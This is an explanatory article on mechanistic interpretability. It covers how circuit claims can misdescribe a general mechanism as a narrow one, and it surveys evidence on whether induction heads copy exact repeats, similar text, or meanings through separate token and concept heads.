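# When a general mechanism also produces a narrow behaviour: how to read circuit claims in neural networks

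## What does a circuit claim say, and how can one mechanism contain another?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Researchers try to work this out afterwards, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Much of their work consists of circuit claims, which argue that a small part of a network, called a circuit, produces a particular behaviour, such as repeating a name that occurred earlier in a text.

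A circuit claim can identify the right component but misdescribe what it does. A component found by studying repeated names may copy any repeated word, and names may just be the cases the researcher tested. Absorption here means that a general mechanism produces a narrow behaviour and the network has no separate mechanism for it. This differs from "feature absorption", in which a specific feature in a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to break activations into simpler features) activates in place of a general feature that should have been active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists feature absorption among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

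### Inside a transformer

Most of the disputed circuits come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at each token's position. This vector starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Later layers can use what earlier layers added to the stream, but the stream itself does no processing.

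Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) transform the information at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's operation splits into two independent pieces. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head adds to position i the vector

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

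The attention weights A_ij determine where the head reads from, and the head computes them by comparing the vectors at positions i and j. The matrix product W_O W_V determines what information the head carries over and the form in which it writes it. Since different matrices govern reading and writing, a head can be broad in one and narrow in the other. It might attend only to exact repeats but copy whatever it finds beside them, or attend to anything vaguely similar but write only one kind of content. So a description of a head can be too narrow about where it reads, what it writes, or both.

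*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) represents a whole model as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention head 10 in layer 6 or the MLP block in layer 5, and the edges are direct causal pathways between them. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and edges, that supposedly suffices to produce a behaviour.

Researchers test such claims by interfering with activations, the values that components output on a given input. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Path patching replaces only the values passed along chosen paths through the network with values from a second input, called the counterfactual input. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations between all inputs that the explanation treats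 as equivalent.

### The three parts of a circuit claim

A complete circuit claim has the form "these components compute this function on these inputs". Each of the three parts can be wrong while the other two are right.

Take the components first. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the usual search as one for a minimal subgraph: ablate everything outside it, and performance must stay within some margin ε of the full model's. In practice, as Rai and colleagues describe it, the search method scores every edge on every example, averages the scores over the dataset, and keeps the top-ranked edges until the circuit reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more. Faithfulness here is

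F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the gap in logits between the correct answer and the counterfactual one, G is the full model, C is the circuit running without the rest, and ∅ is the baseline in which activations from a counterfactual prompt have replaced the circuit's own. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses another rule: it selects the top-scoring components for each input separately and then keeps those that turn up in at least a chosen share of the inputs. Both rules have a threshold that somebody has to pick, so membership at the edges of a circuit is partly the researcher's decision.

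A list of components does not determine the function they compute. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic explanation into a "where" (the circuit) and a "what" (the algorithm) and ask whether the field's criteria identify only one of each. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every subnetwork, and many computed XOR perfectly on their own. For any one of these, several incompatible interpretations of its neurons as logic gates fitted the activations equally well. Language models are too large for the same enumeration, but a larger network has more candidate subnetworks, so there is little reason to expect the ambiguity to disappear in larger networks.

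The function a circuit computes also depends on the activations in the rest of the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the notation f_C(x | C̄ = α) for the output of circuit C on input x when every activation outside C is fixed at α. Researchers commonly set α to zero or to an average. These choices can give different functions, so a claim about what the circuit computes is incomplete unless it specifies α.

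Readers most easily forget which inputs a circuit claim covers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit relative to a set of inputs S, on which its output must equal the model's, and places no condition on other inputs. This requirement is weak on its own, because every model trivially satisfies it with a "circuit" consisting of one hidden variable that equals the model's entire output. In empirical work, S is a dataset. Rai and colleagues point out that circuit studies don't formally specify tasks such as addition or indirect object identification, but use a collection of examples instead. For indirect object identification, the examples are unfinished sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John hands an apple to someone; the model should continue with "Mary". A claim about a circuit found with those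 sentences is implicitly limited to similar sentences, and the data don't determine how similar they must be.

### Containment

Let X be a wide set of inputs and S a subset of it. Suppose that a mechanism computes a function f on all of X, and that g is the narrow function that a researcher has observed on S. The mechanism contains the narrow behaviour when

f(x) = g(x) for every x in S.

Because f and g agree on every input in S, we cannot distinguish them using input–output pairs from S, however many we collect.

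For example, suppose a component receives two numbers and passes on the larger, computing f(a, b) = max(a, b). A researcher studies it on a dataset in which the second number is always larger, and concludes that it copies the second number, computing g(a, b) = b. Both functions give 5 on (2, 5) and 9 on (1, 9). They differ on (7, 3), where f gives 7 and g gives 3, but the dataset contains no pair whose first number is larger.

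The researcher's conclusion, "It copies the second number", is also ambiguous. It could mean that the component does so for every pair, which is false. It could mean that the component does so for pairs in which the second number is larger, which is true but incomplete. Or it could mean that the network has a dedicated component for such pairs, inactive on all others, which is also false. All three readings fit the data perfectly. To choose between them, the researcher has to run the model on inputs outside S, or alter activations so that the component receives a combination that no input in S would give it.

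In real networks the equality is approximate, so the two sides need only agree to within a tolerance like the ε above. More functions fit when the tolerance is looser.

There is some evidence about how often one circuit contains another in practice. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, neither did in 7, and only one did in the remaining 86. Containment would produce this one-way transfer, because the circuit for the broader mechanism would also work on the narrower variant, while the narrower circuit would fail on the broader variant. But Rai and colleagues note that two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap would produce it too.

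One of their cases, entity binding, suggests partial overlap. The prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit they found using questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The share of edges common to the circuits for two positions fell steadily with the distance between them, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbours to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This gradual decline fits partial overlap at least as well as nesting. Edge counts alone can't establish containment, because the median overlap across all tasks was almost the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) as for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54).

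### Four situations that look alike

Suppose a researcher finds a component by studying a narrow task, and later learns that it is also active on many other inputs. Absorption would explain this, but so would three other arrangements, and they call for different conclusions about the original claim.

**A general mechanism described too narrowly.** Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gave the standard illustration in an online exchange about how to read small transformers. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron and calls it a golden retriever detector, but it turns out to detect U-shaped floppy ears and so fires for several kinds of dog. Olah's point is that the neuron did one thing all along, and the researcher had the wrong theory of what it was. In the notation above, S is a set of pictures in which golden retrievers, and only they, show such ears; f detects the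 ears and g detects the breed. A picture of a spaniel would reveal the mistake, as would one of a golden retriever with its ears out of the frame. The earlier observations remain correct, since the neuron did fire for those golden retrievers, but the predictions for new pictures change. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) deliberately widened a description in this way in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They defined induction heads by a narrow copying behaviour, then argued that the same heads serve a broader function.

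A component is **polysemantic** when it takes part in several unrelated computations. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, both neurons and attention heads seem to be polysemantic by default. Olah gives the example of a supposed detector of numbers divisible by seven. On broader data, it mostly does other things, and it responds to some of them more strongly than to numbers divisible by seven. This finding is more damaging than the one about the ears, because the original description covers only a minor part of what the component does.

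The formal definition of containment does not separate these two situations. A function f made by combining unrelated functions can still agree with g on S, as the definition requires. The ear detector is different because one short description covers the old cases and also predicts new ones. "Fires for floppy ears" lets us predict the response to a breed that nobody has tried yet, whereas "fires for multiples of seven, and for French quotation marks" is a list that gives no basis for predicting the next entry. Telling the two apart takes some judgement, and the boundary is blurred. Olah concedes that a component with a single meaning is hard to distinguish from one with a strong main function and some slight extra ones.

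The same confusion can arise with whole circuits, because high faithfulness on a wide dataset is poor evidence that a single wide mechanism exists. Rai and colleagues ran a standard discovery method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an equal mix of addition problems and entity-binding prompts. The method returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, but it had mostly combined two separate mechanisms. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 15% occurred only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both, and 2% in neither.

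**Parallel mechanisms.** A network might add numbers by a general procedure and also store "2 + 2 = 4" as a fact. The general procedure agrees with the stored fact on that input, so containment holds, but absorption does not, because the narrow case also has a separate mechanism. A researcher could find that the general mechanism is sufficient for the narrow behaviour and wrongly infer that there is nothing else to find, which is the opposite of the mistake in the golden retriever example. The XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues show that one sufficient circuit does not rule out another, although their many perfect circuits can share neurons and so are not always independent routes to the answer. Ablation can also mislead here, since removing either route may leave the behaviour intact.

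**Shared infrastructure.** Some components may matter to a narrow task only because they matter to every task. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads do a kind of "memory management", reading what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream and writing its negative to make room for other information. They allow that these components may do this only under particular conditions. Damaging such a component could disrupt both name copying and arithmetic. Name copying needs the component, but the component is not the general mechanism behind it, because its output on those sentences is not the name. It does not compute g on S or anywhere else. Some of the 28% of edges common to addition and entity binding may be of this sort.

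Specificity is the degree to which a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines it over six tasks that range from addition and Boolean logic to school science questions. Low specificity is not enough to identify infrastructure, because a general mechanism also has low specificity if it works out the answer in many tasks. A better test is whether the component's output carries the answer. Suppose a researcher transplants that output from a sentence about Mary into one about Susan. If the model now outputs "Mary", the component was carrying the name or something that determines it. If the model still outputs "Susan", infrastructure is the likelier explanation, although a parallel route to the answer could have the same effect.

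## Do the heads that copy repeated text also match text that is only similar?

Induction heads may be the best-known example of a broad mechanism with a narrow description. When a text contains "the cat purred" and later reaches "the cat" again, an induction head finds the earlier "cat" and promotes "purred". The usual description requires the two words to be identical. If the earlier text had said "the kitten purred", a head that matches only identical words would find nothing, while one that matches similar words would still promote "purred". Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models perform this broader function of copying by similarity.

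### The two-head circuit

A single attention head cannot do this alone, because it compares positions using only what their vectors contain. In the first layer, the vector at "purred" represents "purred" and holds nothing about the word before it. So the circuit uses two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "purred" now also records that "cat" came just before.
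2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with these records. The record at "purred" matches, so the head attends to "purred".
3. The induction head copies the token it has attended to, which raises the logit of "purred".

The match hardly depends on the token "purred", though that token determines what the head copies. The rule therefore works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

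Olsson and colleagues tested the need for two layers by changing the architecture. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved sharply early in training in models with two or more layers, just as induction heads formed, but not in one-layer models. They then let each head mix the key at each position (the vector that other positions are compared with) with the previous position's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With that change, one-layer models improved as well.

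Other circuits can produce the same copying. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head copies the position of the previous "cat" to the current "cat", and that the induction head then shifts this position forward by one. An induction head can also match more than one preceding token.

### Why exact matching is an extreme case

How much a head attends from position i to position j depends on a score s_ij, the inner product of a query vector computed at i and a key vector computed at j. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

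A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The inner product of two vectors is large when they point the same way, smaller when they partly align, and zero when they are at right angles. Models usually learn overlapping vectors for related words, so when the target is "cat", "kitten" will tend to score between "cat" itself and an unrelated word. To match only identical tokens, a head needs matrices that remove this overlap and give every other token the same low score. Training can produce such matrices, but the formula alone gives no reason to expect them.

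The exponentials also magnify differences between scores. A position that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 10 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. A head with large scores can therefore put nearly all its attention on the best match, even though its measure of similarity is graded.

### A head that matches "cat" with "kitten"

In an invented example, the current word is "cat", and a head scores each earlier position at 5 times the similarity between "cat" and the word just before that position. "Cat" has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.8 with "kitten" and 0 with "lamp". The head can attend to two positions, the right continuation and a rival that scores 0. In "the kitten purred, the train stopped, the cat", for instance, "purred" is the right continuation and "stopped" is the rival.

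The head's preference is its attention weight on the right continuation minus its weight on the rival. For "kitten" the score is 4. Since exp(4) is 54.6, the weights are 54.6/55.6 = 0.982 and 1/55.6 = 0.018, and the preference is 0.964. The table compares this head with an exact-match head, which scores 5 for an identical word and 0 for anything else.

| Earlier word | Similarity to "cat" | Score | Preference of the similarity head | Preference of the exact-match head |
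|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 5 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| kitten | 0.8 | 4 | 0.964 | 0 |
| lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tests only repeated words and unrelated words will get identical results from the two heads. This is a case of containment in which the set S leaves out similar words such as "kitten".

If the text contains both words, as in "the kitten purred, the cat hissed, the cat", the scores are 4 for "purred" and 5 for "hissed", which give weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The head favours the exact match by almost three to one even though it has no separate part for exact matches, so this preference is not evidence of a separate exact-match mechanism. A better test is a text that contains "kitten" but no earlier "cat".

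A much stronger preference for exact matches would prove no more. If the multiplier is 50 instead of 5, the head puts about 22,000 times as much attention on the word after "cat" as on the word after "kitten" when both are present. When only "kitten" and the rival are present, it still puts almost all its attention on the word after "kitten". A large multiplier makes the head pick the best match available, which is an exact match whenever the text contains one.

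Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful. Trained heads often attend to the first token of the text in this case, with little effect on the output. This token, called a sink, works as a threshold. If the sink scores 45 for the head with a multiplier of 50, "cat" scores 50 and gets a weight of 0.993 against the sink, while "kitten" scores 40 and gets only 0.007. The head then behaves like an exact matcher, although its measure of similarity has not changed. If the sink's score drops to 35, the head matches "kitten" again.

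### Trained and hand-built matchers

Small trained models do use graded matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied artificial sequences in which each token depends on the previous k tokens, by a rule that changes from one sequence to the next. A model has to work out the rule from the sequence itself. They proved that an induction circuit can weight every earlier position by how far its context agrees with the current one. In the simplest version the weight is proportional to

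exp(β · m)

where m is the number of matching tokens, from 0 to k, and β sets how sharply the weights differ. With k = 2 and β = 1, positions that match on two, one and no tokens get weights in the ratio 7.4 : 2.7 : 1. As β grows, the full matches take all the attention whenever there are any, and the circuit ends up counting exact repeats. Earlier theoretical work had analysed only this limit.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on sequences with k = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, and found that what the models learned depended on the data. When contexts that shared their most recent token also had related continuations, the models attended to both full and partial matches, giving more weight to a match in the most recent token than to one in the older token. When partial matches carried no such information and the sequence began with a special marker, the models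 attended only to full matches and to the marker, which served as a sink. Without the marker, they used partial matches even on these data, apparently because there were too few full matches for a reliable estimate. So we can't tell from the circuit's architecture alone whether it will learn exact or graded matching.

However, similarity here means shared tokens, so to these models "kitten" would be no more similar to "cat" than "lamp" is. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) provides a closer analogue of the cat–kitten head by replacing tokens with random vectors. The last vector in each sequence is a transformed and noisy version of an earlier one, and the model must output the vector that came after that earlier one, up to a fixed transformation. No vector repeats exactly, so a head that required an exact match would find none. Transformers trained on this task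 still developed a previous-token head followed by an induction head, and the scores for both rose to nearly 1 just as the error dropped.

Gonon and colleagues also analysed how a simplified version of such a model learns. In some regimes, training keeps enlarging the weights in the direction that best separates the true match from the other positions, and attention narrows to a single position. This is equivalent to steadily increasing the multiplier in the invented head. A head that puts 99% of its attention on one position therefore may not need an exact match.

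Models trained on ordinary text show some of this breadth too. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models, Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention scores with a rule that attends to exact one-token matches and to the first token. This recovered about 65% of the performance that the model lost without the head, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter came from something other than these exact matches. Scherlis also found that the head's output was somewhat fuzzy, since it promoted words close in meaning to the one it attended to.

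If similarity matching is possible, it also has to be worth learning. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, built an induction head by hand, which lets us compare exact and fuzzy matching directly. Their module compares the last few tokens with every earlier stretch of the same length, and each stretch votes for the token that followed it. In the exact version only identical stretches vote. In the fuzzy version, each vote counts for

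exp(−(1 − c)/0.1)

where c is the cosine similarity between vectors that a small trained network assigns to the two stretches. Two stretches come out as similar if they lead to similar predictions of the next word. An exact match has c = 1 and casts a full vote, while a stretch with c = 0.8 casts 0.14 of one. Once the votes are rescaled to add up to 1, this is the softmax formula with a score of 10 times the similarity, so the module is the invented head with 10 in place of 5.

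Fuzzy matching raised the share of next tokens predicted correctly on three collections of text, from 36.7% to 41.1% on BabyLM, from 17.2% to 25.2% on FineWeb and from 37.0% to 38.7% on the Pile. The gain came mostly where the longest exact match was under three tokens. Kim and colleagues kept exact matching for long repeats in their final system. Their results suggest why training might favour similarity matching when exact repeats are scarce, but they can't show that trained heads use it.

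### Olsson and colleagues on large models

For large models, the main evidence is still what Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022. They gave a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and scored every head on two properties. A head does what they call prefix matching if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It does copying if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They used random tokens, none of which is a more plausible next word than another, to rule out heads that merely attend to plausible next words.

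They then examined high-scoring heads on other text. Three examples come from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the model read the same passage in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in the earlier version that would come next in meaning. Its attention moved back and forth to follow differences in word order. The head didn't always raise the logit of the correct translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Its copying score of 0.20 fits that guess, but also means the head meets the copying half of the definition only weakly.

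The pattern-matching head is harder to explain by exact matching. Each line of the test text combined two kinds of word, such as a month and an animal, and ended with a colon and a number that identified the combination. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which has the same pattern but no word in common. It largely ignored "grey bird", which repeats a word but has the wrong pattern. Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions. The figure would be about 25% for a head that chose at random among four equally common patterns, and might be lower for an exact matcher, since the repeated word would draw it to the wrong line.

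Olsson and colleagues hand-picked these heads from one model and call the examples anecdotal. They also didn't run ablations on their large models, so the attention patterns don't establish that the model needs these heads to translate or to recognise patterns. The examples do show that a head can score highly on random repeats and also match text that shares no words.

Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the head runs a general algorithm that reduces to copying when the text repeats, just as translating English into English is literal copying. This would be absorption in the sense used here. The second is that the head copies literally when it reads token vectors directly, and behaves more abstractly when it reads vectors that earlier layers have already processed, in which "cat" and its French translation "chat" may lie close together. In that case, the two behaviours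 would use the same head but receive their input through different paths, so exact copying would still have a partly separate circuit. Both explanations predict the same attention patterns, so those patterns alone can't distinguish between them.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" causes some of the confusion. Variengien's *Some common confusion about induction heads* separates two definitions. The mechanistic definition describes the two-head circuit found in two-layer models without MLP blocks. The behavioural definition is the pair of scores on repeated random tokens. A head that meets the mechanistic definition also meets the behavioural one, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. Researchers who score the heads of a large model and then explain them with the two-head circuit are assuming a mechanism they haven't tested. The assumption is risky because,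 even in two-layer models, the circuit doesn't explain everything such heads do.

Variengien also suggests why many heads might score well on repeated random text. Such text has no grammar, topic or meaning, so copying what came before is almost the only useful way to predict the next token. A head that does complicated things with ordinary text might "fall back" on induction when nothing else is available. This resembles Olsson and colleagues' idea of a general algorithm that reduces to copying, but it is weaker because it doesn't require the head's other work to be a broader form of copying. If that work is unrelated, the head is polysemantic, and its copying is not a special case of a more general mechanism.

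In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, four heads rank in the top 10% on both scores, but they play different roles that the scores do not separate. In the sentences about Mary and John, two of them copy a name into the answer, while the other two affect the answer only through later heads that use their output. The scores also miss some heads. In the discussion below the post, Variengien describes an experiment that replaced the distant part of the text, for one head at a time, with text from another document. For some heads with low induction scores, this clearly worsened the model's predictions, so those heads must have been using the distant text.

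Even heads that pass the test differ from one another. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, some heads almost stopped attending to it, although it contained the same tokens as the others.

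Saanum and Schulz also interleaved three scrambled versions of the phrase. Every version contained the same tokens, so the current token alone could not identify the matching version. Most of the heads attended mainly to earlier copies of the matching version. One head attended to all versions alike at first and to the matching one later, and Saanum and Schulz suggest that it learns from its errors as it processes the sequence. A simpler possibility is that the head gives more weight to longer matches, as in D'Angelo and colleagues' models. Such a head would show much the same change, because there are few matching copies to attend to early in the sequence.

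### A census of attention in a larger model

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B while the model read 100 extracts from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks. Of the rest, 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current one, which is where a head should attend under the standard account of induction. Another 1.7% went to positions that matched on the model's intermediate state instead of on the token, and this could include some matches by similarity. Almost every head divided its attention among several uses, and for the median head the largest use took 23%. So even where the label "induction head" is correct, it may describe a small part of what the head does.

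Longer matches drew more attention. A position that followed a one-token match got 1.71 times the head's average attention at that distance, compared with 3.80 times for a two-token match and 4.6 times for a match of three tokens or more. Oskin interprets this as the exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found in small models. Attention does rise with match length, but it grows by a factor of 2.2 at the first step and 1.2 at the second, whereas a fixed exponential rule would multiply it by the same factor each time. Averaging over many different heads may hide such a rule, or there may not be one.

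Oskin also singled out sixteen heads whose attention to distant text helped most in predicting the next token. These heads copied what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but about half the time it wasn't the occurrence with the longest exact match. When they used a different occurrence and were right, roughly 80% of the time it shared no preceding token with the current text. After "to pay the", for example, they attended to an earlier "to tell the coach" from the same scene. The match on "the" is exact, but something about the content determines which "the" the heads use. Oskin compared only occurrences of the same token, so the comparison could not have detected a match between "cat" and "kitten".

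Oskin hid a seven-digit code next to a particular word in a long document, added three decoys in the same format, and asked for the code using either that word or a description that shared no content word with the passage (for example, "the pet" instead of "the cat"). With the passage 1,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered 95% of the description questions correctly. At 32,000 tokens, it answered 9 of 81 correctly, compared with 72 of 81 when the question used the exact word. When it first wrote down the name of the thing described, its score on the description questions rose to 56 of 81, because it then had a word to match. Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times larger, answered none of 82 description questions correctly at 128,000 tokens, but 77 of 82 with the exact word.

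The cat–kitten head would show a gap of this sort without any separate mechanism. With one competitor, its weights for "cat" and "kitten" are almost equal, at 0.993 and 0.982. With a thousand, they fall to 0.13 and 0.05, so adding competitors reduces the weaker match more. But Oskin also altered the model's memory of the document so that the passage sat just beyond the most recent text, with only three competitors. Mistral-7B then answered 24 of 25 questions that used the exact word and 1 of 25 that used a description. The number of competitors is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and matching by meaning may depend on a route that exact matching does not need. Oskin ablated no heads, so the experiment does not show whether the two routes use the same ones.

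## Can verbatim copying and copying by meaning be separate mechanisms?

If one mechanism copied everything by similarity, exact repeats would be the easiest to copy, because no word is more similar to "cat" than "cat" itself. Any damage that left the model able to copy by meaning should therefore leave verbatim copying intact too. But Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads whose removal impairs verbatim copying while leaving the model able to copy by meaning.

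Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two separate copying mechanisms from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries still understand written words but can't sound them out, and one such patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot". Psychologists explain this with two routes, one from letters to sounds and one from whole words to meanings. Feucht and colleagues looked for a similar division in language models, with tokens in place of letters.

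### Scoring heads for tokens and for whole words

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that mean little on their own. "Waxwing" may become "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time promotes "w" first and "ax" only afterwards. A head that copies the whole word should make "ax" more likely even before the model reaches "w". The test for this has three steps:

1. The clean prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens and "w".
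2. In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is nothing to copy from.
3. The researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt, but at the position just before the final "w" they insert one head's output from the clean prompt. They then measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The concept-copying score of a head h is the average rise over a set of multi-token words and names:

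Concept(h) = mean over c of [ P(c₂ | corrupted, h from clean) − P(c₂ | corrupted) ]

Here c₂ is the second token of the word c. The token-copying score uses random tokens r in place of the word and looks only at the first of them:

Token(h) = mean over r of [ P(r₁ | corrupted, h from clean) − P(r₁ | corrupted) ]

A head might raise the probability of "ax" because it copies lists of several tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second random token. In all four models they studied (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B), the largest effects on that token were at most a third of the largest effects for words.

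The two rankings shared few top heads. Across all heads, the two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the top token heads in Llama-2-7B attended to "window" and the top concept heads attended to "ane". Models tend to store the meaning of a whole word at its last token.

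These scores are good for ranking heads but are a poor measure of how much a head matters. The highest concept score in Llama-2-7B was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, and that was ten times the second highest. The case for two routes therefore depends on what happens when many heads are removed together.

### Removing each set of heads

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list that lacked only its last entry. In the translation task, the first list might be in French and the second in English. Other tasks used synonyms, antonyms or capitalised forms. In two tasks the second list repeated the first, using English words in one task and random tokens in the other. They call the random-token task nonsense copying. To ablate the top-ranked heads, they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary documents, and they compared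 accuracy on 1,024 prompts per task. The results were clearest in Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense copying | Fails | Little change |
| English copying | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely survive | Accuracy falls sharply |

In the top row, the simpler task fails while the harder ones still work. The change in the bottom row therefore can't be explained just by translation being harder than copying and so impaired by any damage. The top row also counts against a single similarity matcher, which should easily handle nonsense tokens that repeat exactly.

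The result for the concept heads is more informative than the one for the token heads. Feucht and colleagues identified the token heads using random tokens, so it is not very surprising that copying nonsense depends on them. They identified the concept heads by their effect on the second token of a repeated word. That test involves no translation or synonyms, yet translation and synonym tasks failed without these heads.

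English copying survives the ablation of either the token heads or the concept heads because either set is enough for it. To copy "windowpane", a model can transfer the tokens "window", "p" and "ane" one after another, or it can transfer the meaning and then write the English word for it. Copying random tokens requires the token heads because there is no meaning to transfer, while translation requires the concept heads because verbatim copying gives the wrong answer. The concept heads' computation contains English copying in the sense defined earlier, since it gives the same output as verbatim copying on English words. But the network also has token heads that copy those words separately, so the two sets are parallel mechanisms. A researcher who tested only English words would have found each set dispensable.

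The difference is easier to see in whole sentences. Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B, about 3% of its 1,024 heads, and had it repeat a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. The model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". It also dropped a phrase and changed the word order, but kept most of the sense. Llama-3-8B, altered in the same way, turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression.

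A likely explanation is that the token heads normally settle the exact wording, while the remaining route supplies only meanings, so the model has to find the words again. In a list of English words, the meaning of each item usually leaves one obvious choice. The meaning of a sentence can be worded in many ways, and each departure from the original changes the context for the words that follow.

These are selected examples, and they depend on the choice of 32, which Feucht and colleagues call a "sweet spot" where the models paraphrase but have not yet stopped copying. Not every model kept the meaning of its input. When the damaged models had to write out a whole list of English words with no completed entries to follow, Llama-3-8B reproduced the words without their numbers, Llama-2-7B wrote sentences that used the words, and OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B produced none of the words. So English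 copying survives in the table partly because the model is given nine correct entries first.

### Where the separation weakens

Some heads score well on both measures. Head 2 in layer 11 of Llama-2-7B has the third-highest token-copying score, but it also attends to the ends of words. Head 23 in layer 13 ranks among the concept heads and also gives some attention to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may "just copy the next 'thing'", whether that is a token or a word. If so, these heads run a general mechanism, and token copying is one case of it. They could equally be polysemantic, choosing where to attend in two unrelated ways. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because each score is an average over one kind of input.

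A second worry is that the experiment might only distinguish long words from short ones. Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated some of the ablations on Llama-2-7B with the number of tokens per word held fixed. Removing the concept heads harmed translation less for single-token French words than for longer ones, but it still harmed translation more than it harmed verbatim copying. They conclude that token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. The invented head that matches "cat" with "kitten" therefore remains somewhat plausible, since common short words like these are often single tokens.

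The two kinds of copying are less separate in the other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, and Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. They note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others, so the two kinds of copying may still be "somewhat fused" in it. Some of OLMo's top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which is consistent with a gradual separation, but Pythia's heads show no such clear pattern.

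If the mechanisms do separate during training, a single model might use one set of heads for both kinds of copying early on and two sets later. Two models aren't enough to establish this, particularly as they also differ in their training data. But the evidence for parallel mechanisms is strong only for the Llama models, and for Pythia a partly shared mechanism fits at least as well.

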